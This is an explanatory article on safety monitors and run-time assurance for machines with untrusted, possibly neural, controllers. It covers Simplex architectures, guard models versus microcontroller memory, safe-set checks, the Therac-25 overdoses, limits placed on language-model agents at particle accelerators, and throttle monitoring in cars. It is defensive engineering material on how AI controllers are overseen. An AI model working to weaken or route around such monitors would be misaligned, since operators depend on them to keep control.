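# Safety monitors on small hardware: what they can guarantee about AI controllers

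## What a small safety monitor is, and why it is not a model

A safety monitor is a small, trusted device that tracks what a machine is doing and intervenes when the machine is about to break a fixed rule. It may cut the power to a radiation beam, close a throttle or pull an aircraft out of a dive. Engineers have built such devices for decades out of relays, logic chips and microcontrollers, the single-chip computers that run washing machines and car engines. Neural networks now control some of these machines, and nobody has a practical way to prove that a large network will never issue a dangerous command. If a monitor sits between the network and the motors, engineers can prove something about the monitor, which is much simpler, without having to prove anything about the network.

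The arrangement has four parts: the machine, with its sensors and actuators, a controller, a monitor and a backup action. The *controller* generates commands for the machine. It may be a learned model, and the safety argument does not assume that it behaves correctly. The *monitor* reads the machine's state, the controller's commands, or both. The *backup action* is a simple response that engineers trust, such as full braking. Many times a second, the controller sends a command and the monitor checks it. If the check passes, the machine carries out the command unchanged; otherwise it performs the backup action.

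The general name for this is *run-time assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a mechanism that takes in the machine's state and the command the controller wants, and outputs the command the machine will get. It must first keep the machine safe, and second, change the wanted command as little as possible. The definition doesn't depend on how the controller works. For example, in the system that pulls an F-16 up before it hits the ground, the unverified controller is a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof therefore gets no harder when the controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to redo it when the controller changes. They add that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the controller.

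*Simplex* is the switching form, in which either the controller or the backup action controls the machine. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that it began as a way to try out new controllers on machines where a failure would be dangerous. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the result has the safety of the first and the features of the second.

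An alternative to the switch solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the safe command closest to the controller's command. This gives smoother motion but needs more computing, which is a reason to prefer the switch on small hardware. Near the boundary, the switch can flip back and forth and wear out the actuators, so designers often keep the backup action in place until the machine meets a release condition.

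Running three copies of the controller and taking a vote would not do the same job. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to design faults that the copies share, and that such faults are common in learned components. Simplex relies on a backup that is different from the controller and much simpler. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues describe the result as a separation of capability from authority. The controller can be as capable as its builders like, but it has authority over the machine only while the monitor's conditions hold.

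### The trusted computing base

Security engineers use the term *trusted computing base* for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. In a monitored car, that means the monitor's code, the compiler that translated it, the processor, the distance sensor, the wiring that lets the monitor override the controller, and the brakes. A bug in any of these can invalidate the guarantee. The controller is outside the base, so a bug there may reduce the car's performance but leaves the guarantee intact.

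The classic conditions on such a base come from a study for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The problem was large shared computers on which some users had clearance for secret files and others did not. The study assumed that any user might be malicious and might write a program to seize the machine. Its answer was a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. The mechanism had to meet three conditions:

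- it is tamper-proof;
- every reference invokes it;
- it is small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

The same conditions apply, almost word for word, when the monitor guards a motor instead of a secret file. The second condition, *complete mediation*, then requires every command that could cause the harm to pass through the monitor. A spare wire from the controller to the motor violates this condition, and so does a maintenance mode that skips the check. Anderson held that if a designer suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. For a machine, tamper-proofing means that the controller cannot rewrite the monitor's limits or deprive it of processor time.

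Anderson's worked example shows how the conditions can conflict. A Honeywell computer of the day had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a kind. But the operating system mostly ran with that check off, even when doing a user's work, so the check was not always in force. If the operating system is counted as the monitor instead, the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which Anderson judged too many for complete analysis. Teams of hired attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried. Anderson would have given little weight even to a failed attack as evidence of security, because the system's security would still be unknown.

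Anderson listed the assumptions behind the concept: properly working hardware, physical protection of the equipment, and reliable identification of users. A safety monitor also assumes the first two, but it needs accurate sensors instead of reliable user identification.

### Guard models and microcontrollers

There is a real case for using a neural network as the monitor, because it can judge situations that no formula covers. It still looks like a hopeless candidate if 300,000 instructions were too many, but companies that run chatbots already use models as monitors. A *guard model* is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical one, which takes in written safety policies, a list of hazard categories and the conversation so far, and returns a verdict with a category.

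The smallest Qwen3Guard has about 600 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers can compress each weight to 4 bits, but the weights still take up about 300 megabytes, and the model needs more memory for the text and intermediate results. A good microcontroller has roughly 1 megabyte of working memory.

Guard models have not been getting smaller lately. Among those tested in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, the smallest from 2025 and the smallest from 2026 both have 0.6 billion weights. In *UniGuard* (2026), versions with 4 and 8 billion weights performed only marginally better than one with 0.6 billion, so that size is a reasonable reference point. Makers differ on what counts as "small". Mistral AI describes *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) as compact, while Astroware offers *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B* for "edge" use, meaning on or near the device. Pioneer's *GLiGuard*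 only classifies text and doesn't generate it, which saves a good deal of computation. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) use an even smaller model in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*.

The other side of the comparison has three chips. STMicroelectronics' *STM32V8 series* describes a new high-end microcontroller for industry, and Texas Instruments' *TMS570LC4357 EP* describes a chip for safety-critical uses. The largest of the three is a car chip from Infineon. *AURIX™ TC4Dx microcontroller family* gives its working memory, and the datasheet, *AURIX™ 32-bit TC4Dx A-step* (2025), confirms its program storage.

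| Guard model or chip | Memory |
|---|---|
| Shieldstral 1.0, 3.8 billion weights | needs 1,900 MB at 4 bits |
| HaloGuard, 0.8 billion | needs 400 MB |
| Qwen3Guard, smallest version, 0.6 billion | needs 300 MB |
| GLiGuard, 0.3 billion | needs 150 MB |
| Islam and Surdeanu's smallest, 22 million | needs 11 MB |
| Infineon TC4Dx | has 10 MB working memory, 20 MB program storage |
| STMicroelectronics STM32V8 | has 1.5 MB working memory, 4 MB program storage |
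| Texas Instruments TMS570LC4357 | has 0.5 MB working memory, 4 MB program storage |

The 0.6-billion-weight guard is 200 times the size of the STM32V8's working memory and 15 times the size of the Infineon chip's program storage. The two groups overlap only at the extreme, where Islam and Surdeanu's smallest classifier would fit into the Infineon chip's storage. After training on one data set, that classifier scored 84.2 out of 100 on the same set and 56.6 on a set of real chatbot prompts, while a version with 304 million weights scored 87.5 and 70.0. It also classifies prompts, so it could not check brake pressures.

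A designer could attach external memory to the STM32V8, which has connections for it, but speed then becomes the problem. To reach a verdict, the processor must fetch nearly all the weights at least once. Even at a gigabyte per second, one pass over 300 megabytes takes 0.3 seconds, and a car at 10 metres per second travels 3 metres in that time. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that real guard models are slower, taking on the order of seconds on an ordinary processor without a graphics chip. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), which covers robots whose models turn images and instructions into movement, warns that the time spent on a diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis should prevent.

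Monitors also differ in what they do after a bad verdict. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) contrasts run-time assurance, which has a verified fallback, with the usual chatbot guard, which scores a finished response and then blocks or rewrites it. Blocking is a reasonable backup action for text because a conversation can stop anywhere, but a car travelling at 10 metres per second keeps moving if it receives no command.

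### Why fitting is not enough

Much smaller networks do fit. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) compares networks that look for intruders in industrial data traffic. They take up 4.7 to 39.9 kilobytes, well under the 250 to 500 kilobytes usually budgeted for machine learning on tiny devices. STMicroelectronics demonstrates a small vision network on the STM32V8, with its weights stored on the chip. So memory alone doesn't justify keeping networks out of the monitor.

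One reason engineers give is timing. A monitor needs a known limit on how long it can take to answer, because a single late answer can mean a missed intervention. Nesti and colleagues note that the software and accelerators for neural networks are designed for good average speed, and that graphics chips in particular shorten the average delay but make individual delays vary widely. This is a strong argument against large models but a weaker one against a tiny network on a plain microcontroller, which typically performs the same fixed series of multiplications every time, so an engineer can bound its running time.

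Certification is a harder obstacle for neural networks. Commercial aviation rules, as Hobbs and colleagues summarise them, require evidence about every failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can supply that evidence by flying and waiting. Developers must get it from the design, by tracing each piece of code to a written requirement and showing that the code meets it, but a single weight in a network does not correspond to any requirement.

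The strongest kind of evidence is *formal verification*, a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a design or program meets a written specification. Zheng and colleagues report that large models face two obstacles to this, scale and specification. Scale is less of a problem for small networks, and researchers have proved properties of some, but specification remains a problem. A proof that a network recognises every pedestrian needs a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and nobody has one. Without it, engineers fall back on test data, which is weaker evidence. The intrusion detectors, for example, failed to generalise from one domain to another, according to the study's title.

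Nesti and colleagues do allow the monitor to use a network to estimate which states are recoverable, and advise certifying the network's behaviour first. This is sensible, but when a task is specified precisely enough for the proof, a formula or table will often do the job more simply.

### The safe set

A monitor that checks a machine must act while the backup action can still succeed, whereas one that checks a calculation can wait for the result. If an untrusted program sorts a list incorrectly, a small trusted program can find the error in the finished list and sort the items again by a slow method that is known to work. The first attempt does no harm. A car, however, has already moved by the time a command turns out to be wrong, and the backup action may then come too late.

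Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall at 10 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, which is 100 / 10 = 10 metres. The car can still stop when it is 12 metres from the wall, but at 8 metres it will certainly crash, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues use a more extreme example of a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, which would need about 200 metres to stop with the same brakes.

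Being clear of the wall is therefore not enough to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues call the states that obey the rule now the *constraint set*. The *safe set* is smaller and contains only the states from which the backup action can still prevent the accident.

A real monitor also has to allow for delay. Say 0.1 seconds pass between one check and the moment the brakes could bite after the next. The safety argument does not trust the controller, so it must assume the worst thing the controller could do in that time, which is to accelerate at the engine's limit, here 3 metres per second squared. During the delay the car covers 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 1.015 metres and reaches 10.3 metres per second. Braking from there takes 10.3² / 10 = 10.609 metres. The total is about 11.6 metres. For distance *d*, speed *v*, delay *t*, acceleration *a* and braking rate *b*, the check is

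*d* ≥ *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b*

With the fixed numbers filled in, it shrinks to

*d* ≥ (0.1*v* + 0.16) × *v* + 0.024

That is two multiplications, two additions and a comparison, which the cheapest microcontroller can do thousands of times a second.

The proof that it works is nearly as short. If the check passes, the car has room to brake to a stop even after the controller's worst 0.1 seconds. At the next check, either the condition holds again and the same reasoning applies, or it fails and the car brakes with enough room to stop. As long as the car starts in a safe state, it never reaches the wall, whatever the controller does. However, the proof depends on its constants. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 18.7 metres, and a monitor still set for 5 will let it get too close.

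The same idea applies to machines with many more variables than distance and speed. A set of states is safe if every state in it obeys the rule and the machine never leaves the set when it starts inside it and follows the backup action. Mathematicians call a set with this second property *forward invariant*. The safe set depends on the backup action, so a car that can swerve as well as brake may have a larger safe set than one that can only brake.

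A monitor can check whether the current state is inside the safe set in two ways. In the first, engineers compute the set in advance and store it as a formula or a table, so the monitor has little to compute while running. The drawback is that the sets people can compute are usually smaller than the true one. In one example from Hobbs and colleagues, the permitted states form a square and the precomputed safe set is an ellipse inside it, covering about 69 per cent of the area. The monitor would intervene in some of the excluded states even though the system could recover from them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a scheme that addresses this problem by keeping several backup controllers and assembling a safe region to suit the circumstances. In simulation and on a physical robot, the scheme kept a path-following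 task safe when the experimenters injected faults and when the controller was a network trained by imitation.

The other way is to simulate the backup action on board. The computer runs a model of the machine forward from its current state and checks the rule at each step. It also checks that the simulation ends in a state that will stay safe, such as a car at rest or an aircraft circling clear of terrain. For the car above, 0.1 seconds of delay and 2.06 seconds of braking make 216 steps of 10 milliseconds, which is still a trivial amount of computation. This method copes better with changing surroundings and with machines too complicated for a precomputed set. But forecast errors tend to grow with the length of the simulation, and the check can miss a violation between two steps. Engineers can also combine the methods by stopping the simulation once it reaches a precomputed safe set, which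 happens sooner if the set is larger.

### Safety and liveness properties

"The car never hits the wall" is a *safety property*, a rule that something bad never happens. If the car breaks the rule, it does so at a definite moment, so a monitor has a specific event to prevent.

"The car eventually reaches its destination" is a *liveness property*, a requirement that something good eventually happens. No finite observation can refute it, because the car might still arrive later.

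Like other small monitors, the wall monitor enforces only a safety property, so a car that never leaves its parking space passes every check.

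## Therac-25: a radiotherapy machine that replaced hardware interlocks with software

A radiotherapy machine must never fire its strongest beam unless the right equipment is between the beam and the patient, a safety property much like the wall monitor's. Makers traditionally enforced this rule with *interlocks*, mechanisms that prevent a dangerous action unless set conditions hold. Interlocks are often wired rather than programmed. The Therac-25, which Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold from late 1982, relied on software for much of this protection. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators. The controller was a conventional program that one person had written in assembly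 language over several years, and most of the safety checks were in the same program.

### Two beams and one turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons and used them in two ways. For shallow tumours, it sent a weak electron beam into the patient, and magnets swept the beam across the treatment area. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target, which gave off X-rays that passed through a cone-shaped filter that evened out their intensity. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the electron current to deliver a comparable dose.

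A turntable carried the equipment for both modes and rotated the right set into the beam's path. A third position used a mirror to reflect light from a lamp, showing staff where the beam would land. The beam was not supposed to fire in this position.

If the machine produced the current used for X-rays while the target and filter were out of the way, the raw electron beam hit the patient at roughly 100 times its usual strength. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation), and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. In one accident, the machine delivered an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads to about a centimetre of a man's back in less than a second.

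The earlier Therac-20 had the same two modes. AECL and a French company, CGR, had made it by adding a minicomputer to an older machine that could run without one. It kept that machine's mechanical interlocks, along with independent circuits that monitored how the electron beam swept. If the computer set the machine up wrongly, these circuits kept the beam off.

AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all of the earlier hardware interlocks. The program turned the turntable, checked its position using three small switches and controlled whether the beam could fire. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the number.

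### The edit that the set-up routine missed

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. Operators often made this mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the other fields and saw the message "beam ready".

The program consisted of several tasks that took turns on one processor and communicated through variables in shared memory. Leveson and Turner trace the failure through them:

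1. The keyboard task stored the mode and energy in a two-byte variable. When the cursor reached the bottom line, the task set a flag to mark data entry as complete.
2. The set-up task used one of the two bytes to look up the beam settings, here those for X-rays. It then began to set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
3. During the wait, a delay routine ran several times and was supposed to look for edits. It looked only while a second flag was set, and it cleared that flag on its first pass, so it ignored any later edit.
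4. The operator changed "x" to "e" within the 8 seconds. The keyboard task updated the screen and the two-byte variable.
5. Another task read the other byte and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The set-up task finished with the magnets, found the first flag still set and moved on. That flag recorded only that the cursor had once reached the bottom line.

The machine now had the beam settings for X-rays and the turntable position for electrons, and no part of the program compared the two. This was a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which concurrent activities finish. A slow typist would never have triggered it. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, had needed practice to reproduce the fault, and AECL's engineers could not do so until he explained that they had to type quickly.

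The machine's dose measurement also failed, because its sensors, called ion chambers, received so much radiation that they saturated and gave a low reading. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The operator pressed "P" for "proceed", as she usually did when the machine paused, and it fired again.

### The counter that rolled over

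The second fault involved a position check that worked almost every time. On 17 January 1987, an operator in Yakima, Washington, had turned the turntable to the mirror position to line up a patient. The program had to check that the turntable had left that position before the beam fired.

While the machine got ready, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable called Class3 on each pass. A separate housekeeping task then read Class3 and checked the turntable only if the value was not zero. But Class3 was a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass and the task skipped the check. The scheduler started tasks every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran once per cycle, the turntable went unchecked for a tenth of a second about every 26 seconds.

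The operator gave the "set" command at such a moment, and the program turned on the full beam with the mirror in its path and no target. Leveson and Turner report that AECL repaired the software by having it store a fixed non-zero number in Class3 on each pass instead of adding one.

| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Patient lost a breast and the use of her arm | Unknown |
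| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Patient died of cancer in November; the overdose had destroyed her hip | Unknown |
| December 1985, Yakima | Unknown, probably much lower | Patient survived with scarring and minor disability | Unknown |
| 21 March 1986, Tyler | 16,500–25,000 | Patient became paralysed and died five months later | Missed edit |
| 11 April 1986, Tyler | About 25,000 in AECL's re-creation | Patient died on 1 May | Missed edit |
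| 17 January 1987, Yakima | 8,000–10,000 instead of 86 | Patient died in April from complications of the overdose | Counter |

### Why the check was not independent

The housekeeping task could detect a turntable in the wrong position, but a variable written by the set-up code controlled whether it ran the check. In the terms of Anderson's 1972 study, the design lacked complete mediation, because the task skipped the check on one pass in 256. It was not tamper-proof either, because the controller could overwrite the monitor's data, and it did so by accident, with no intelligence involved.

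Leveson and Turner found that the Therac-25's software tasks shared memory with no real synchronisation, so a task could test a variable and then act on the result after another task had changed it. Running a controller and its check on the same processor creates a further dependence, because a crash can stop both. Engineers can keep two programs apart on one processor if they prove the separation, as with the seL4 kernel on an unmanned helicopter, but AECL's home-made operating system had no such proven separation.

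A wired interlock avoids the problem more simply. The circuit that powers the beam can include a switch that closes only when the target is in place, and no value in the computer's memory can close that switch.

The best evidence that hardware interlocks matter comes from the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on its Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students arrived, sometimes three times a week and then not for months. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the same bug that had killed patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20, protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, and the result was a blown fuse. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the two machines differed in other ways.

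The Therac-20's interlocks had also hidden the bug. Its fuses had been blowing since the centre acquired the machine, and AECL had meanwhile reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25. A clean record on a guarded machine is good evidence about the controller and its guard together, but little evidence of how the controller will behave without the guard.

### The hardware that regulators required

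In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate position sensor for the turntable, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November. AECL did not install one. After the Tyler accidents, AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to pull the cap off the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the letter inadequate because it described neither the defect nor the hazard.

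After the second Yakima accident, the FDA told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment. An internal memo, which Leveson and Turner quote, conceded that the agency could not find every way in which the software might fail. It therefore required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL's final plan of July 1987 included these changes:

- a circuit, independent of the software, that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse, where the old software had needed three high readings and about 0.3 seconds;
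- a sensor that shows operators the exact position of the turntable;
- an interlock with a bending magnet to ensure that the target and filter are in place in X-ray mode;
- a block on the beam when the turntable is in the mirror position or between positions.

An outside consultant then inspected the most dangerous parts of the code. The consultant found no faulty path in the routines that swept the beam and selected its energy, but could not express much confidence because the code was too complex. AECL added interlocks for those two functions that did not depend on the computer. The refitted machines went back into service, and nobody reported another overdose.

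### Interlocks fail too

AECL first suspected the hardware in the Hamilton accident, and the hardware did have two weaknesses. A single broken connection to one of the three position switches could produce an ambiguous reading. The plunger that locked the turntable could also extend when the turntable was far out of place, which gave a second false indication. AECL corrected both weaknesses and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at Yakima relied on that claim when they ruled out an overdose in December 1985. Despite the hardware weaknesses, Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton accident.

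Designers can also get an interlock wrong from the start. When AECL described its new turntable circuit to the FDA in 1987, it wrote "high" for some signals that should have been "low", and vice versa.

Leveson and Turner argue that hardware failures are easier to protect against than software failures because hardware fails in fewer ways, even though switches wear out and software does not. For example, a designer can wire a switch so that a broken connection stops the beam. This wiring doesn't protect against contacts that have stuck closed, so someone has to test the switch regularly or install a second one. Reactor protection systems go further and use several redundant channels.

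Bypassing is harder to prevent by design. A technician who needs to run a machine with its cover off can bridge the switch with a wire and forget to remove it. Frequent false alarms also train people to override real ones. One Therac-25 clinic had 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the "P" key let an operator dismiss up to five pauses before the machine required a reset. In Hamilton, the operator tried the treatment five times while the display read "no dose". AECL's final plan removed this override for every fault in the dose system.

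A hardware backup can also lose its independence if software controls it. In *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, Leveson observes that this is often the case for the hardware backups that remain. That software is then part of the trusted computing base again, and its bugs can disable the backup.

### Language-model agents at particle accelerators

Language models have begun to run procedures on research accelerators, so operators now have to decide where to put their own checks. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at the Advanced Light Source in California, a ring of electrons that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. In a test, a physicist asked it in plain English to measure how the beam's size changes as certain magnets open and close.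 The agent found the right control channels, wrote the script, moved the magnets through 30 positions in each direction and plotted the results. Preparation took minutes instead of hours.

The agent had to get an operator's approval before it could change anything on the machine. *Osprey*, the framework it runs on, makes this approval configurable, so a facility can also allow fully automatic runs (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025). Approval is useful, but it is a weaker safeguard than an interlock because an operator who has approved a hundred harmless scripts may stop reading them carefully, as the Therac-25 operators did with malfunction codes.

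The Advanced Photon Source near Chicago also uses Osprey. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) advises facilities to treat an agent as a fallible operator. Existing machine-protection systems keep final authority, and limits on movement and exposure belong in firmware or the control system where possible. On the Photon Source's accelerator, agents mostly read data. They can write only to listed channels within set limits, and so far they do so only in narrow procedures, such as running an existing measurement routine on the injector.

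Some of the Therac-25's problems recur in this setting. Two programs may command the same instrument at once, and a lock inside the agent's software cannot stop a second program that sends commands directly. Du and colleagues therefore recommend a shared lock as near the instrument as possible, at a point that every program's commands pass through, so that only the program holding the lock can move anything. Osprey does not yet arbitrate between agents that compete for the same part of the accelerator. Du and colleagues also suggest a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway is still software, but the agent cannot change it, and it lets the agent write only to the channels its task needs, whatever code the agent runs.

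*Lightfall* (2026), which describes a control platform for X-ray experiments, separates AI control from safety protection most explicitly. Its agent, a Claude model, has no role in protecting people or equipment. Device controllers enforce motion limits, and independent hardware guards against radiation and controls access to the enclosures.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes layers of protection at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, including beam-loss monitors, an interlock system, a beam-dump system and passive absorbers, which are blocks of material that intercept stray particles without needing any signal.

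Hardware of this kind protects people and equipment, but an agent can still seriously disrupt the schedule. A magnet setting can be within its permitted range and still be wrong for the experiment. If a wrong setting makes the Advanced Light Source lose its beam, dozens of experiments typically stop for at least half an hour.

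## Engine control units: the three-level throttle monitor and the Toyota dispute

In a car with an electronic throttle, sensors measure the accelerator pedal's position, a computer works out how much torque (turning force) the driver wants, and a motor moves the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. No cable connects the pedal to the engine. The computer is an *electronic control unit* (ECU), which is embedded in the vehicle and runs one or more of its functions. The hazard is unintended torque. A fault in the sensors, the computer or the motor could make the car surge forward when nobody has pressed the pedal.

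The matching safety property is that the engine never delivers much more torque than the driver requests. Closing the throttle or cutting the fuel works at almost any moment, so the monitor doesn't have to forecast the car's path as the wall monitor did. The main difficulty is that the controller and its check usually share a processor, as they did in the Therac-25.

### The E-Gas concept

Audi, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and Volkswagen found that their engine monitors were nearly alike. They agreed on a common design that suppliers could also use without legal or patent worries, according to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019). The name comes from the German word for the accelerator pedal. Großmann, Hirz and Fabian (2016), in *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept*, date the design to the 1990s and note that other vehicle systems now use it too. It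 has three levels:

- Level 1 is the controller. It computes the torque and sets the throttle, fuel and ignition. It also looks for simple faults such as a broken sensor wire.
- Level 2 is the monitor, a separate piece of software that usually runs on the same processor. It computes the permitted torque by a simpler route and compares this limit with an estimate of what the engine is delivering.
- Level 3 checks the processor. A separate chip sends it test questions and can cut the output stages, the circuits that power the throttle motor and fuel injectors.

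Level 2 can be much simpler than Level 1 because it needs only an upper limit, whereas Level 1 also has to meet emission rules, save fuel and keep gear changes smooth.

Suppose a driver presses the pedal lightly to request 40 newton-metres, and an electrical disturbance changes the stored number to 200. Level 1 opens the throttle, and its diagnostics detect no fault because the throttle is where the command put it. Level 2 reads the pedal separately and looks up a limit of, say, 70 newton-metres, which is the requested 40 plus a margin of 30. It estimates from the airflow that the engine is producing 200, which exceeds the limit, so the check fails.

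One failed comparison might only be noise, so *EGAS Architecture Concept* distinguishes an "assumed" defect from a "confirmed" one, which triggers the main reaction. If Level 2 compares every 40 milliseconds and needs five failures in a row, it confirms a defect in 0.2 seconds. A car that surges at 3 metres per second squared gains 0.6 metres per second in that time and travels 6 centimetres too far. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) allows the throttle of a light vehicle one second to return to idle, in which time the same surge would add 3 metres per second and carry the car 1.5 metres too far.

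Now suppose the disturbance has damaged the processor, so that Level 2's comparison is wrong as well. The Level 3 chip tests the processor without using a model of torque. It sends the processor a question, and the processor must run test calculations and return the right answer on time. After repeated wrong or late answers, the chip disables the output stages, and a spring pulls the throttle nearly shut.

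That last step depends on a shut-off circuit that may go unused for years and could fail unnoticed. The guidelines require the ECU to test the circuit in every driving cycle, so it finds a failure at the next start rather than in an emergency. They also call for staged reactions and permit stopping the engine only when nothing milder will keep the car controllable, since a car that loses power while overtaking is also in danger.

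Chipmakers now design for this scheme. Texas Instruments describes a microcontroller with two kinds of processing unit, one that can run Level 1 and another that can run Level 2. The designer still has to add an external device for Level 3.

### Watchdogs and lockstep cores

The Level 3 chip is an elaborate *watchdog*. A basic watchdog is a timer that resets the processor unless the program restarts the timer at regular intervals. It catches a program that has frozen completely, but it can miss a partial failure if the instruction that restarts the timer keeps running. A faulty program is less likely to pass the Level 3 chip's test questions by accident. Engineers can also have each part of the monitor record that it has run, so that a skipped step produces a wrong answer.

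*Lockstep cores* check the processor continuously. Two cores run the same instructions, often a few clock cycles apart so that one disturbance doesn't hit both at the same instruction, and a circuit compares their outputs. The Texas Instruments safety chip in the memory table above works this way. Lockstep catches hardware faults very quickly, but it can't catch software errors because both cores run the same software. In a Therac-25 with lockstep cores, the one-byte counter would have rolled over to zero on both, so the circuit would have found no difference.

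### Integrity levels and how designers split them

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, first appeared in 2011. Engineers who follow it score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises, 1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 is hardest to control). The standard's table for combining these scores is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest *automotive safety integrity level*; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM, for "quality management", and needs only ordinary quality control.

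A torque surge in traffic could kill someone (severity 3) and could happen on almost any drive (exposure 4). The hazard is then rated B if nearly every driver can hold the car with the brakes (controllability 1), or D if most drivers can't (controllability 3). *EGAS Architecture Concept* describes the three-level design as suitable for B and below, and a second main processor as preferable for C and D.

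In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*, Van Eikema Hommes, Becker and Najm (2018) derived 204 requirements for a single function, a diesel car's electronic throttle. Becker (2020) applied the same process to electric vehicles, which have no throttle valve but can still deliver torque that nobody requested.

Designers may also *decompose* a strict requirement, or split it between two independent parts. They can split a D requirement into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. The last split matches run-time assurance, where a complex controller stays at QM and a simple monitor carries the full D requirement. But designers must show that no single fault, such as a failed power supply or a corrupted shared variable, can make both parts fail.

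### NASA's search for an electronic cause

Toyota gave the Camry an electronic throttle in the 2002 model year. In the following years, many Toyota owners reported sudden acceleration, and the company recalled cars because floor mats could trap the pedal and some pedals stuck. In 2010, NHTSA asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) concentrates on the 2005 Camry. The investigators had six cars from owners who had complained, as well as drawings and source code.

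The Camry had a main processor, a monitor chip and five fail-safe modes. In one of these modes, the ECU cut fuel above 2,500 revolutions per minute if either pedal sensor showed a released pedal. NASA identified two hypothetical ways for the car to accelerate without storing a fault code.

The first needed two electrical faults in the pedal sensors that together imitated a real press of the pedal. Part of this had happened in one failed pedal, where the team found that a *tin whisker*, a hair-like metal crystal, had connected the two sensor signals. However, such faults should usually leave fault codes, and warranty records didn't show the expected pattern.

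The second was a software fault that opened the throttle, kept fuel and ignition working and went undetected by the monitor. The team searched more than 280,000 lines of code and found no path that would cause such a fault. Tests with strong electromagnetic interference slowed or stalled some engines but never made one surge.

The complaints also gave little support to an electronic cause. Reports of unintended acceleration did not rise consistently across Toyota's models when the electronic throttle arrived, though they did rise with publicity. The reports were very rare, at about one per 1.4 billion miles. At that rate, Toyota's 35 million miles of road testing between 2005 and 2010 would produce only 0.025 events on average, so the lack of a failure in those tests is almost no evidence that the electronics were sound.

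NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that owners described. It added that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could show that such complex electronics and software had no errors. In 1972, Anderson had made a similar point about a large operating system.

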